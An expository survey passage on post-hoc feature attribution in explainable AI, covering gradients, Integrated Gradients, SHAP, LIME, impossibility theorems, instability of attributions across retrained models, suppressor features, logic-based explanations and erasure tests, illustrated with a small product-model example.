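# What comes after post-hoc feature attribution in explainable AI

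## Feature attribution and surrogate models, and the questions they leave open

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research aimed at showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. A neural network can learn to tell a wolf from a husky without anyone writing down rules for doing so. Training adjusts a very large number of weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, and an engineer who reads those weights afterwards learns almost nothing about any one prediction. Older systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a medical program from the early 1970s, used rules that people had written by hand, so it could list the rules behind a diagnosis.

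Explanations of a model can be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for a model that wasn't designed to provide one. An intrinsic explanation comes from the structure of a model designed to be understood, such as a short decision tree, where the path from the top to the answer is the reason for the answer. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so a bank can keep its most accurate model and add explanations later. But the explanation is then separate from the model and may not match it. Intrinsic designs seem to avoid this problem, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" also need testing. Their example was attention, the set of weights with which many language models mix information from different words. Some researchers had treated these weights as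 a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

From about 2013 to 2020, most work in explainable AI went into two overlapping kinds of post-hoc methods. Feature attribution gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score meant to measure how much it contributed to one prediction. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, either near one input or across all inputs. The two kinds overlap because the coefficients of a linear surrogate can serve as attribution scores.

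### Where the methods came from

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, measured how sensitive an image classifier's score for a class was to each pixel and drew the result as a "saliency map", which took only one backward pass through the network to compute. Although the network was trained only on whole-image labels, the maps located objects well enough for the researchers to use them in that year's ImageNet localisation contest, where their error was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a cruder method, covering parts of the image one at a time and observing the classifier's output.

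The name XAI spread with a funding programme from DARPA, the US military's research agency. In August 2016 the agency issued a call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), for systems that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. The intended user was someone like an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on an algorithm's recommendation. The call sketched three strategies: change deep networks to learn more explainable features, build models that are interpretable from the start, or treat any model as a black box and infer an approximate, explainable model from its behaviour. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by the programme's managers, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

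For the black-box strategy, DARPA pointed to LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced that same year in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). One of their demonstrations shows its appeal. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of a single prediction revealed a fault that was not apparent from the accuracy figure. The classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. On separately gathered web pages about the two subjects, it got only 57.3% right.

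Two methods supported by theorems followed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing winnings. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients.

### Several answers for one product

A very small model illustrates what these methods compute. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$, and take the input $(2, 1)$, where the output is 2. To measure how much each feature contributed, most methods need a baseline, a reference input that stands for a feature being absent. Here the baseline is $(0, 0)$, where the output is 0.

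**The gradient.** Saliency maps use the derivative

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output $f$ changes when feature $i$ moves slightly away from its value in the input $x$ and everything else stays put. Simonyan and colleagues kept only its size, dropping the sign, and read a large value as marking a pixel that needs little change to move the score a lot. For the product, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the other way round, so the gradient at $(2, 1)$ is $(1, 2)$. No baseline enters.

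A gradient can miss an input's contribution altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although raising $x$ from 0 produced the entire output.

**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to add up gradients along the whole way from the baseline:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

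Here $x'$ is the baseline, $x_i'$ is its value for feature $i$, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (at the baseline) to 1 (at the input) along a straight line. In the example, the line passes through the points $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. For $x_1$, the derivative along the line is $\alpha$, whose integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives 1. For $x_2$, the derivative is $2\alpha$, whose integral is 1, and multiplying by the distance 1 also gives 1. The scores $(1, 1)$ sum to 2, which equals the output minus the baseline output. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. "Additive completeness" is a safer label, because the property guarantees only that the scores add up to this difference. Integrated Gradients always has this property. Its inventors also argued that it is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations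 of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and provide sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

**Shapley values.** SHAP treats features as players who join a game one after another:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

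$F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any subset of $F$ without feature $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracketed term is how much adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes the output. The fraction is the probability that the features added before $i$ are exactly those in $S$ when features are added in random order. In the example, let absent features take their baseline value. Then $x_1$ contributes 0 if it is added first, since $2 \cdot 0 = 0$, and 2 if it is added second. The average is 1 for $x_1$, and likewise for $x_2$.

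Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form that satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the output exactly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group as before. The theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, but $v$ determines what it means for a feature to be absent. They define $v$ as the model's average output over the possible values of the missing features, given the known ones. In practice, their estimators often simplify this by assuming that the features are independent.

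**Removing one feature at a time** applies the covered-image idea to numbers. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 2. The scores $(2, 2)$ sum to 4, twice the output they are meant to explain.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can both give $(1, 1)$, but they do not agree in general. Sundararajan and colleagues compared them on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients gave $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values gave $(½, ½)$, because neither feature alone raises the output above zero. The researchers called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

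**LIME.** A local surrogate comes from minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The sum runs over altered versions $z$ of the input $x$. For each one, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input are still there (words in a text, patches in an image). The simple model $g$, usually linear, is fitted to reproduce $f$ from that list, and its coefficients are the explanation. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity, for instance a cap on the number of words. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered version and the original grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast.

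The product's input has four versions: both features on, either one off, and both off. Suppose the fit includes each version once, and the linear model has an intercept and no penalty. If $D^2$ is the number of features switched off, weighted least squares gives each feature the coefficient $2/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 1.96 at $\sigma = 0.5$, 1.46 at $\sigma = 1$ and 1.06 at $\sigma = 3$. A narrow neighbourhood nearly reproduces the one-at-a-time scores of 2, a wide one approaches the Shapley values of 1, and nothing in the model favours either. The kind of neighbourhood matters as much as its width. If the altered inputs are points scattered evenly around $(2, 1)$ instead of on/off versions, the best linear fit has coefficients $(1, 2)$, which is the gradient.

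| Method | Question it addresses | Scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this feature moves slightly? | 1 and 2 |
| Removing one feature | How much output disappears if this feature alone goes to its baseline? | 2 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | How much of the rise is due to this feature if both move together from the baseline? | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | How much does this feature add on average, over all orders of arrival? | 1 and 1 |
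| LIME, on/off versions | Which linear formula best imitates the model nearby? | from nearly 2 each (narrow) to nearly 1 each (wide) |

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular methods, including all those in the table, amount to fitting a linear model to the complex one, and that they differ only in the neighbourhood they fit it over and how they measure error. For example, the regression version of SHAP is LIME with different weights, which force the fit to be exact when all features are present and when none are. So we cannot say which attribution is "best" without first specifying the neighbourhood.

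Users of LIME mostly keep the default width. Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, point out that the version for tables sets this width, $\sigma$, to 0.75 without giving a reason. When they varied it for a classifier of wines, the explanation of the same prediction changed drastically, and at 0.1 every coefficient was zero. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that with enough samples LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model up to proportion, and gives zero to features the model ignores. But they proved that a coefficient can vanish at certain widths, and found misleading artefacts when the model is a decision tree. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is still no widely accepted rule for choosing the width on real data.

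### Faithful, plausible, useful

All the scores in the table are correct, so it is hard to say which of them is faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model computes, and it only makes sense relative to a stated question and a test. For example, the pair $(1, 1)$ faithfully describes average contributions from a zero baseline, but not how the output reacts to small changes.

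Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce comments on a model's decisions that read well, but nothing makes those comments reflect how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They suggest this may be the worst combination of plausibility and faithfulness.

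An explanation is useful, in the sense adopted here, if it measurably improves a person's performance on a stated task. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show this, in which a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Conversely, a complete printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to most people. Ribeiro and colleagues made the milder point that even a linear model stops being interpretable once hundreds or thousands of features matter.

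These distinctions are still used beyond the methods that prompted them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates the same three properties, calling usefulness "utility", when judging highlighted words, free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning from language models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so someone will always find an input on which the two disagree. They would rather know for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough.

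### What remains open

The most basic difficulty is choosing which question a score should answer, and this choice usually goes unstated. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list five choices that can affect a score, including what a feature's absence means and which altered inputs count as near, and they want authors to report them alongside the heat map. The choice of baseline alone can change the result greatly. In the running example, moving it from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ makes Integrated Gradients give $(0, 2)$, with all the credit going to $x_2$ because $x_1$ no longer differs from the baseline. For images, a common baseline is a black picture. The formula then gives any black pixel in the input a score of exactly zero, whatever the network does with it, which seems a poor way to explain how a classifier recognises a black cat.

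Attributions are hard to check. The obvious test is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the prediction changes. Sundararajan and colleagues considered such tests before they turned to axioms, but objected that the altered image may be unlike the network's training data, so the prediction score could fall for that reason alone. They could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. This problem does not arise when the right answer is known. Ribeiro and colleagues restricted some simple classifiers to at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. It is unclear how far this result extends to deep networks, and several saliency methods later failed tests on them.

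Users must also interpret what a highlighted region means. In a second demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without it. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlights. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same students answered twice, a second look may account for part of this large shift. The highlights only marked a patch of background, which the students themselves identified as snow, and the experimenters reported that the classifier also responded to a light area at the bottom of the picture. Samek (2024), in *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, makes the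 general point that attribution shows where the important features are, but not what they are or how the model uses them. Some properties have no specific location. For example, a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which highlighting patches cannot reveal.

Attribution scores can mislead someone deciding which feature to change. Suppose someone wants to raise the output of the product model and can add one unit to one feature. Adding it to $x_1$ gives $3 \cdot 1 = 3$, and adding it to $x_2$ gives $2 \cdot 2 = 4$. The gradient $(1, 2)$ points to the better choice, while the scores $(1, 1)$ suggest that the choice doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at such questions. Mistakes of this kind are easy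 to make in practice. The paper cites a clinical-trial study in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. In the product model with baseline $(2, 0)$, $x_1$ scores exactly zero, yet raising it from 2 to 3 increases the output by 50%.

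## What mathematics says attributions can and cannot show

In the product model, a feature with a score of exactly zero could still raise the output by half. Bilodeau and colleagues showed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024 that replacing the odd baseline with a better one would not fix this problem. They treated reading an attribution as a statistical test, which makes it possible to calculate how often the reader will be wrong.

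### Reading a score as a hypothesis test

Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise the model's output. Either it would or it wouldn't, and the user has only the attribution scores to go on. Let $h(\phi)$ be the probability that the user answers "it would" after seeing the scores $\phi$. Two numbers measure how good this rule is:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \in F_1} h(\Phi(f, x)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \min_{f \in F_0} \big[1 - h(\Phi(f, x))\big].$$

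Here $\Phi(f, x)$ is the set of scores that the attribution method gives for model $f$ at input $x$. The set $F_1$ contains the models whose output would rise, and $F_0$ contains the others. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across models in $F_1$, that the rule correctly answers "it would". Specificity is the lowest probability, across models in $F_0$, that it correctly answers "it would not". Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, while always answering "it would" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores, so the scores are useful only if using them raises the sum above 1.

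Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give the same score to two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Consider two models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises from 0 with slope 3 until $x = 0.5$, where it reaches 1.5, and then falls with slope −1, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Integrated Gradients integrates the slope from the baseline to the input, which gives $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ for B. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the baseline output, which is also 1. Model A also gets 1 from both methods. Yet a small increase in the feature at $x = 1$ raises A's output and lowers B's. Suppose a user who sees a score of 1 predicts with probability $p$ that a small increase would raise the output, and otherwise predicts that it would lower it. The user is right about A with probability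 $p$ and about B with probability $1 - p$, so their average accuracy across the two models is 1/2 for any $p$.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens for every attribution method that is complete and linear, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. Additive completeness is the property that forced the score to be 1 for both A and B. Linearity means, roughly, that adding models together adds their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, these methods give each feature its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline (or its average value, if the baseline is a set of inputs). One can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and bend the function elsewhere to produce any score. A model class is rich enough if it allows this bending. Functions made of a few straight pieces are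 enough, and neural networks easily satisfy the condition. Linear models do not, and for them the score divided by the distance from the baseline is exactly the slope.

The same argument applies when people use attributions to check whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the snow behind the wolves, or for algorithmic recourse, which means telling a rejected applicant what to change to be accepted. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it lacks additive completeness. The gradient gives correct answers about slopes in a small enough neighbourhood, but it is not guaranteed to do so for larger changes.

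A theorem about the worst model in a class doesn't show whether ordinary trained models behave the same way. The researchers therefore also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients again often did little better than guessing. I think these results are more worrying than the theorem, because nobody had built the models to be hard for attribution methods.

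Bilodeau and colleagues suggest skipping the attribution and querying the model. For example, comparing $f(1) = 1$ with $f(1.1) = 0.9$ shows that model B's output falls when $x$ goes from 1 to 1.1. For a question about a whole region, one can run the model on many points drawn from it and count how often the behavior in question occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues proved how many evaluations give a stated reliability, and in one worked example the number is about 20,000. That many evaluations take little compute for a credit-scoring model on tabular data but a lot for a very large network. Querying also requires a definite question, and people often look at a heat map because they don't have one yet.

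Other results show that no method can be good at everything. Han and colleagues used their shared framework for eight methods to prove that no attribution method fits best in every neighbourhood, a result they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Recourse also conflicts with robustness, the requirement that similar inputs get similar scores. Suppose a model accepts any $x$ below −1 or above 1, and an applicant can move by at most 1.5. An applicant at −0.8 can be accepted only by moving down, and one at 0.8 only by moving up, so a score that points in the helpful direction is negative at −0.8 and positive at 0.8. If the score varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in between, and an applicant there gets no direction even though a move could get them accepted.

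### Retraining and the Rashomon set

So far we have assumed a fixed model, but in practice people retrain models, and many different models can predict about equally well on the same task. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing. Some researchers expect a large Rashomon set to include a simple model, but models in the set can also have conflicting attributions. If two features are almost always equal in the data, then $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and $f = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ make almost the same predictions, but SHAP gives all the credit to $x_1$, all of it to $x_2$, or half to each, respectively.

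Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem and proved it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They showed that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance in a model, for instance by average absolute SHAP value, can be faithful, stable and full at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's importance scores do. It is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed. It is full if it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (The paper calls a full ranking "complete", which is unrelated to additive completeness.)

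The proof is short. Suppose one good model gives $j$ more importance than $k$, and another gives $k$ more than $j$. A full ranking has to place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Stability then requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on such a pair of models existing. One does exist if two features play exactly symmetrical roles in the data, because swapping them inside a trained model produces a new model that predicts equally well with the importances exchanged. Real features are rarely so symmetrical, and their importance order is unstable only when they are similarly important as well as correlated. In a standard breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped at a rate of 48% across retrained models, where 50%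 is the maximum. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped at a rate of only 2% because one clearly matters more than the other. Loan data from Lending Club contained several correlated pairs but showed no instability.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. They used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed places in more than 10% of the runs. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count, so datasets with more features are more likely to be counted. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The 68% figure therefore means that most datasets contain some pair whose order is unreliable, not that 68% of SHAP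 rankings are worthless.

In a simulation of lending, researchers generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on the model. This matters where the law requires lenders to give reasons for rejecting an applicant.

Their remedy, DASH, is to train many models and average the importance scores. Features whose order changes from run to run end up with nearly equal averages, and the user reports them as tied. In effect, DASH gives up the full ranking to gain stability. It requires training perhaps 25 models, and sometimes more. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, the flip rate was still 30% with averages of 25 models. It fell to zero at 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so this may only reflect that the average of all of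 them never changes. By the paper's own formula, about 120 models are needed.

An average of attributions over models describes what the data and the training procedure tend to produce. A medical researcher looking for predictors of cancer wants to know that, but an applicant rejected by a bank was judged by a single model. If that model relies on area, a faithful explanation of it names area, even if the next model would rely on perimeter. Caraker and colleagues recognise both purposes, and for debugging a deployed model they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

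### Models of different kinds

Retraining changes the random seed but keeps the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares five types trained on 24 datasets, four of them tree-based and the fifth a logistic regression, which turns a linear formula into a probability. All five models predicted the same label in about 68% of cases. For those cases, the SHAP rankings of every pair of models were compared, giving 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation, was below 0.5 in 35.4% of them. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

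On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending by defendants in the United States, the top-ranked feature for people whom both models labelled high-risk was prior convictions under XGBoost and age under logistic regression. In census data on income, the top features were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the logistic regression but not XGBoost, although both made the same predictions for these people.

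Part of the reason is that the two kinds of model compute different things. For a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times its distance from the average, $w_1(x_1 - m_1)$, whatever the other features are. For the product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ with independent features whose averages are $m_1$ and $m_2$, it is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - m_1)(x_2 + m_2),$$

so the credit for $x_1$ also depends on $x_2$. Trees can represent such an interaction and a linear formula cannot. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will therefore not close the gap.

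The evidence for model type as the main cause is weaker than the title suggests. The models agreed on labels but differed in average accuracy, which was 0.79 for logistic regression and about 0.82 for the trees. In another experiment, on fixed training data, two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, which the paper presents as proof that randomness in training plays no part. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost without random sampling of the data produces identical models whatever the seed, so the two models were probably identical. In a comparison that included neural networks, two networks disagreed almost as much as a network and a tree did.

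| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

This is separate from the disagreement between attribution methods on one fixed model. Here the method stays the same while the model changes, and each set of scores may be perfectly faithful to its own model.

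### Features that matter to the model but not to the outcome

A faithful score can also mislead by crediting a feature that, on its own, carries no information about the target. Suppose one sensor reads $x_1 = y + n$, where $y$ is the quantity to predict and $n$ is noise, and a second sensor records only the noise, $x_2 = n$. The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $y$ exactly. At the input $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1. Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of image backgrounds that reveal the lighting, and notes that popular attribution methods systematically credit suppressors even in linear problems.

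Whether this is an error depends on the question. Changing $x_2$ changes the model's output, so a score of zero would be unfaithful to what the model computes. But a doctor who reads the −1 as a sign that $x_2$ is related to the disease would be wrong. Some researchers want a definition of correct attribution that excludes this mistake. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) cites a paper by Haufe and colleagues titled *Explainable AI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness*. One proposal from this line of work is to count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

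*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that testing each feature alone can miss features that matter, because two features can each be uninformative alone and still matter together. It attributes the problem with suppressors to collider bias. The reading $x_1$ is a common effect of the signal $y$ and the noise $n$. Among cases with the same reading, more noise means less signal, so $x_2$ becomes informative about $y$ only once $x_1$ is known. Distinguishing this from a direct link between $x_2$ and $y$ requires knowing the causal structure behind the data, which the trained model doesn't reveal.

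### When a local explanation is informative

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues depends on how little the user knows about the model beforehand. A score of 1 is useless if the model could be A or B, but it settles the matter if the model has to be linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, made this precise. They start from a class of functions that the user considers possible. Once the user learns the prediction at the input $x_0$, only the functions that agree with it remain; call them $F_{\text{predict}}$. Once the user also learns the explanation, only those that would have the same explanation remain, $F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

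$$R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(F_{\text{predict}}).$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit labels assigned by coin toss to $n$ random points. The inequality means that the functions that remain possible are less flexible as a class than before, so the user has learned something about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Ruling out a handful of functions isn't enough to satisfy it. The definition also excludes an "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction, since this rules out no functions even though it is perfectly faithful.

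For a linear function, the prediction and gradient at a point identify the function completely, so the gradient is informative. If the function can also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point may reflect only a ripple, and Günther and colleagues proved that it is then no longer informative. The same holds for the class of all differentiable functions. The gradient still describes the function well very close to the point, but the definition of "informative" concerns what the user learns about the rest of the function.

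Although SHAP averages over inputs far from $x_0$, its values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A decision tree of unlimited depth can isolate those points in very small regions, give them outputs that produce the required scores, and have any outputs elsewhere. SHAP is therefore uninformative on such trees, but it becomes informative on trees of limited depth if $n$ is large enough. Gradients become informative on functions whose slopes are not too steep and do not change too quickly.

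A developer who can't promise that the whole model is simple can still make a local promise. Suppose the slope at the input is 1, together with a guarantee that within a distance of 1 the slope changes by at most 2 per unit. Then an increase of $h$ raises the output by at least

$$\int_0^h (1 - 2t)\, dt = h - h^2,$$

which is positive for every $h$ between 0 and 1. The bare gradient would justify no such conclusion. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients with a guarantee of this kind are informative for all differentiable functions whose slopes stay below some bound.

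A fair objection is that training produces only a small part of the class of all differentiable functions, or of all trees, so someone explaining an ordinary trained network knows more about it than that it is differentiable. But that knowledge has to be stated before anyone can check it, and current explanations rarely include it.

### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

Günther and colleagues also studied anchors, which are rules such as "income above a given level and age within a given range". A rule that holds for 99% of the cases it covers can still be uninformative when the model is a tree of unlimited depth. A rule without exceptions is more informative, and logic-based explanation methods are designed to produce such rules.

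*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of feature values that fixes the predicted class, whatever allowed values the other features take. Suppose a model approves an application when $x_1 \cdot x_2$ is at least 1, and both features lie between 0.5 and 2. At the input $(2, 1)$, the value $x_1 = 2$ is an explanation on its own, because the product cannot fall below $2 \cdot 0.5 = 1$. The value $x_2 = 1$ isn't, because $x_1$ could be 0.5. At $(2, 2)$ there are two explanations, because either value is enough on its own.

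A common way to find a sufficient set of features is to fix every feature at its value and then free them one at a time. Each time a feature is freed, a solver checks whether any allowed combination of values for the free features could change the class. If so, the feature is fixed again; if not, it stays free. The features still fixed at the end are the explanation, which depends on the order chosen. Whatever the order, the explanation comes with a proof that those features guarantee the class, which SHAP values lack. But it doesn't measure how much each feature contributes or show which way the output would move.

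The checks are manageable for ensembles of trees. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compared SHAP with a logic-based tool, VoTE-XAI, on 268 correctly detected attacks from three datasets of mobile network traffic with up to 478 features. The logic-based explanations were shorter and varied less between attacks of the same type. The two methods often selected different features, although VoTE-XAI missed none of the features that SHAP ranked highest. The difference in length was almost inevitable, because the paper counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, whereas VoTE-XAI's sets are minimal by construction.

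Neural networks are much harder. Each check requires proving that no allowed change to the free features can alter the network's decision, and according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), tools for this do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. The paper avoids part of the problem by using neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each take one feature. The number of checks then grows only logarithmically with the number of features, and each check involves a small network instead of the whole model.

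For other networks, researchers usually let the free features change only slightly. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this restriction as necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. With this restriction, the guarantee covers only slightly altered versions of a picture, not every picture that shares the chosen pixels. *FAME* (2026) replaces exact checks with faster, conservative approximations. It used them to produce the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a standard image network, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The selected pixels still guarantee the prediction within the permitted changes, but they may include some that an exact method would drop.

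## Tests of attributions against the models they explain

Solvers can prove that an explanation guarantees a prediction only for fairly small networks or small changes to the input. For other models, researchers check attribution scores by experiment. They usually don't know which features the model relied on, so they can't compare the scores with the right answer. Instead, they use several tests, each of which can mislead in a different way. They remove the features with high scores, retrain the model without those features, randomize the model's weights, or build a case where they know the right answer.

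### Erasure tests

An erasure test removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The film starts slowly but has a superb ending" a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and an attribution method ranks "superb" first. Removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.40, while removing "film", a word picked at random, lowers it only to 0.85. The larger drop for "superb" seems to support the ranking.

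Researchers who work on text usually report two numbers:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Here $r$ is the set of top-ranked words, $x \setminus r$ is the review without them, and $f(r)$ is the prediction from those words alone. For "superb", comprehensiveness is 0.50. If "superb" alone gives a probability of 0.80, sufficiency is 0.10, which is good because a low value means the word nearly reproduces the prediction. For images, researchers more often plot how the prediction changes as pixels are removed or restored. Deletion removes pixels from the highest score downwards, while insertion starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls early during deletion and rises early during insertion.

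Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about the same feature. For the model $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so each has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the output depends only on these two features. Either feature alone also gives 1, so each has perfect sufficiency. The product $x_1 \cdot x_2$ gives the opposite result at the same input, because removing either feature reduces the output to 0 and neither feature alone produces any output.

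### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting "superb" leaves "The film starts slowly but has a ending". Few reviews in the training data look like that, and training didn't determine how the classifier should respond to them. Some of the drop to 0.40 may therefore come from the broken sentence. If replacing "superb" with the neutral word "long" gives 0.60, then losing the praise accounts for a drop of about 0.30, and the other 0.20 may come from the unfamiliar wording. Deleting the random word, "film", doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the broken sentence, because it breaks the sentence in a different place, where the break may lower the score less.

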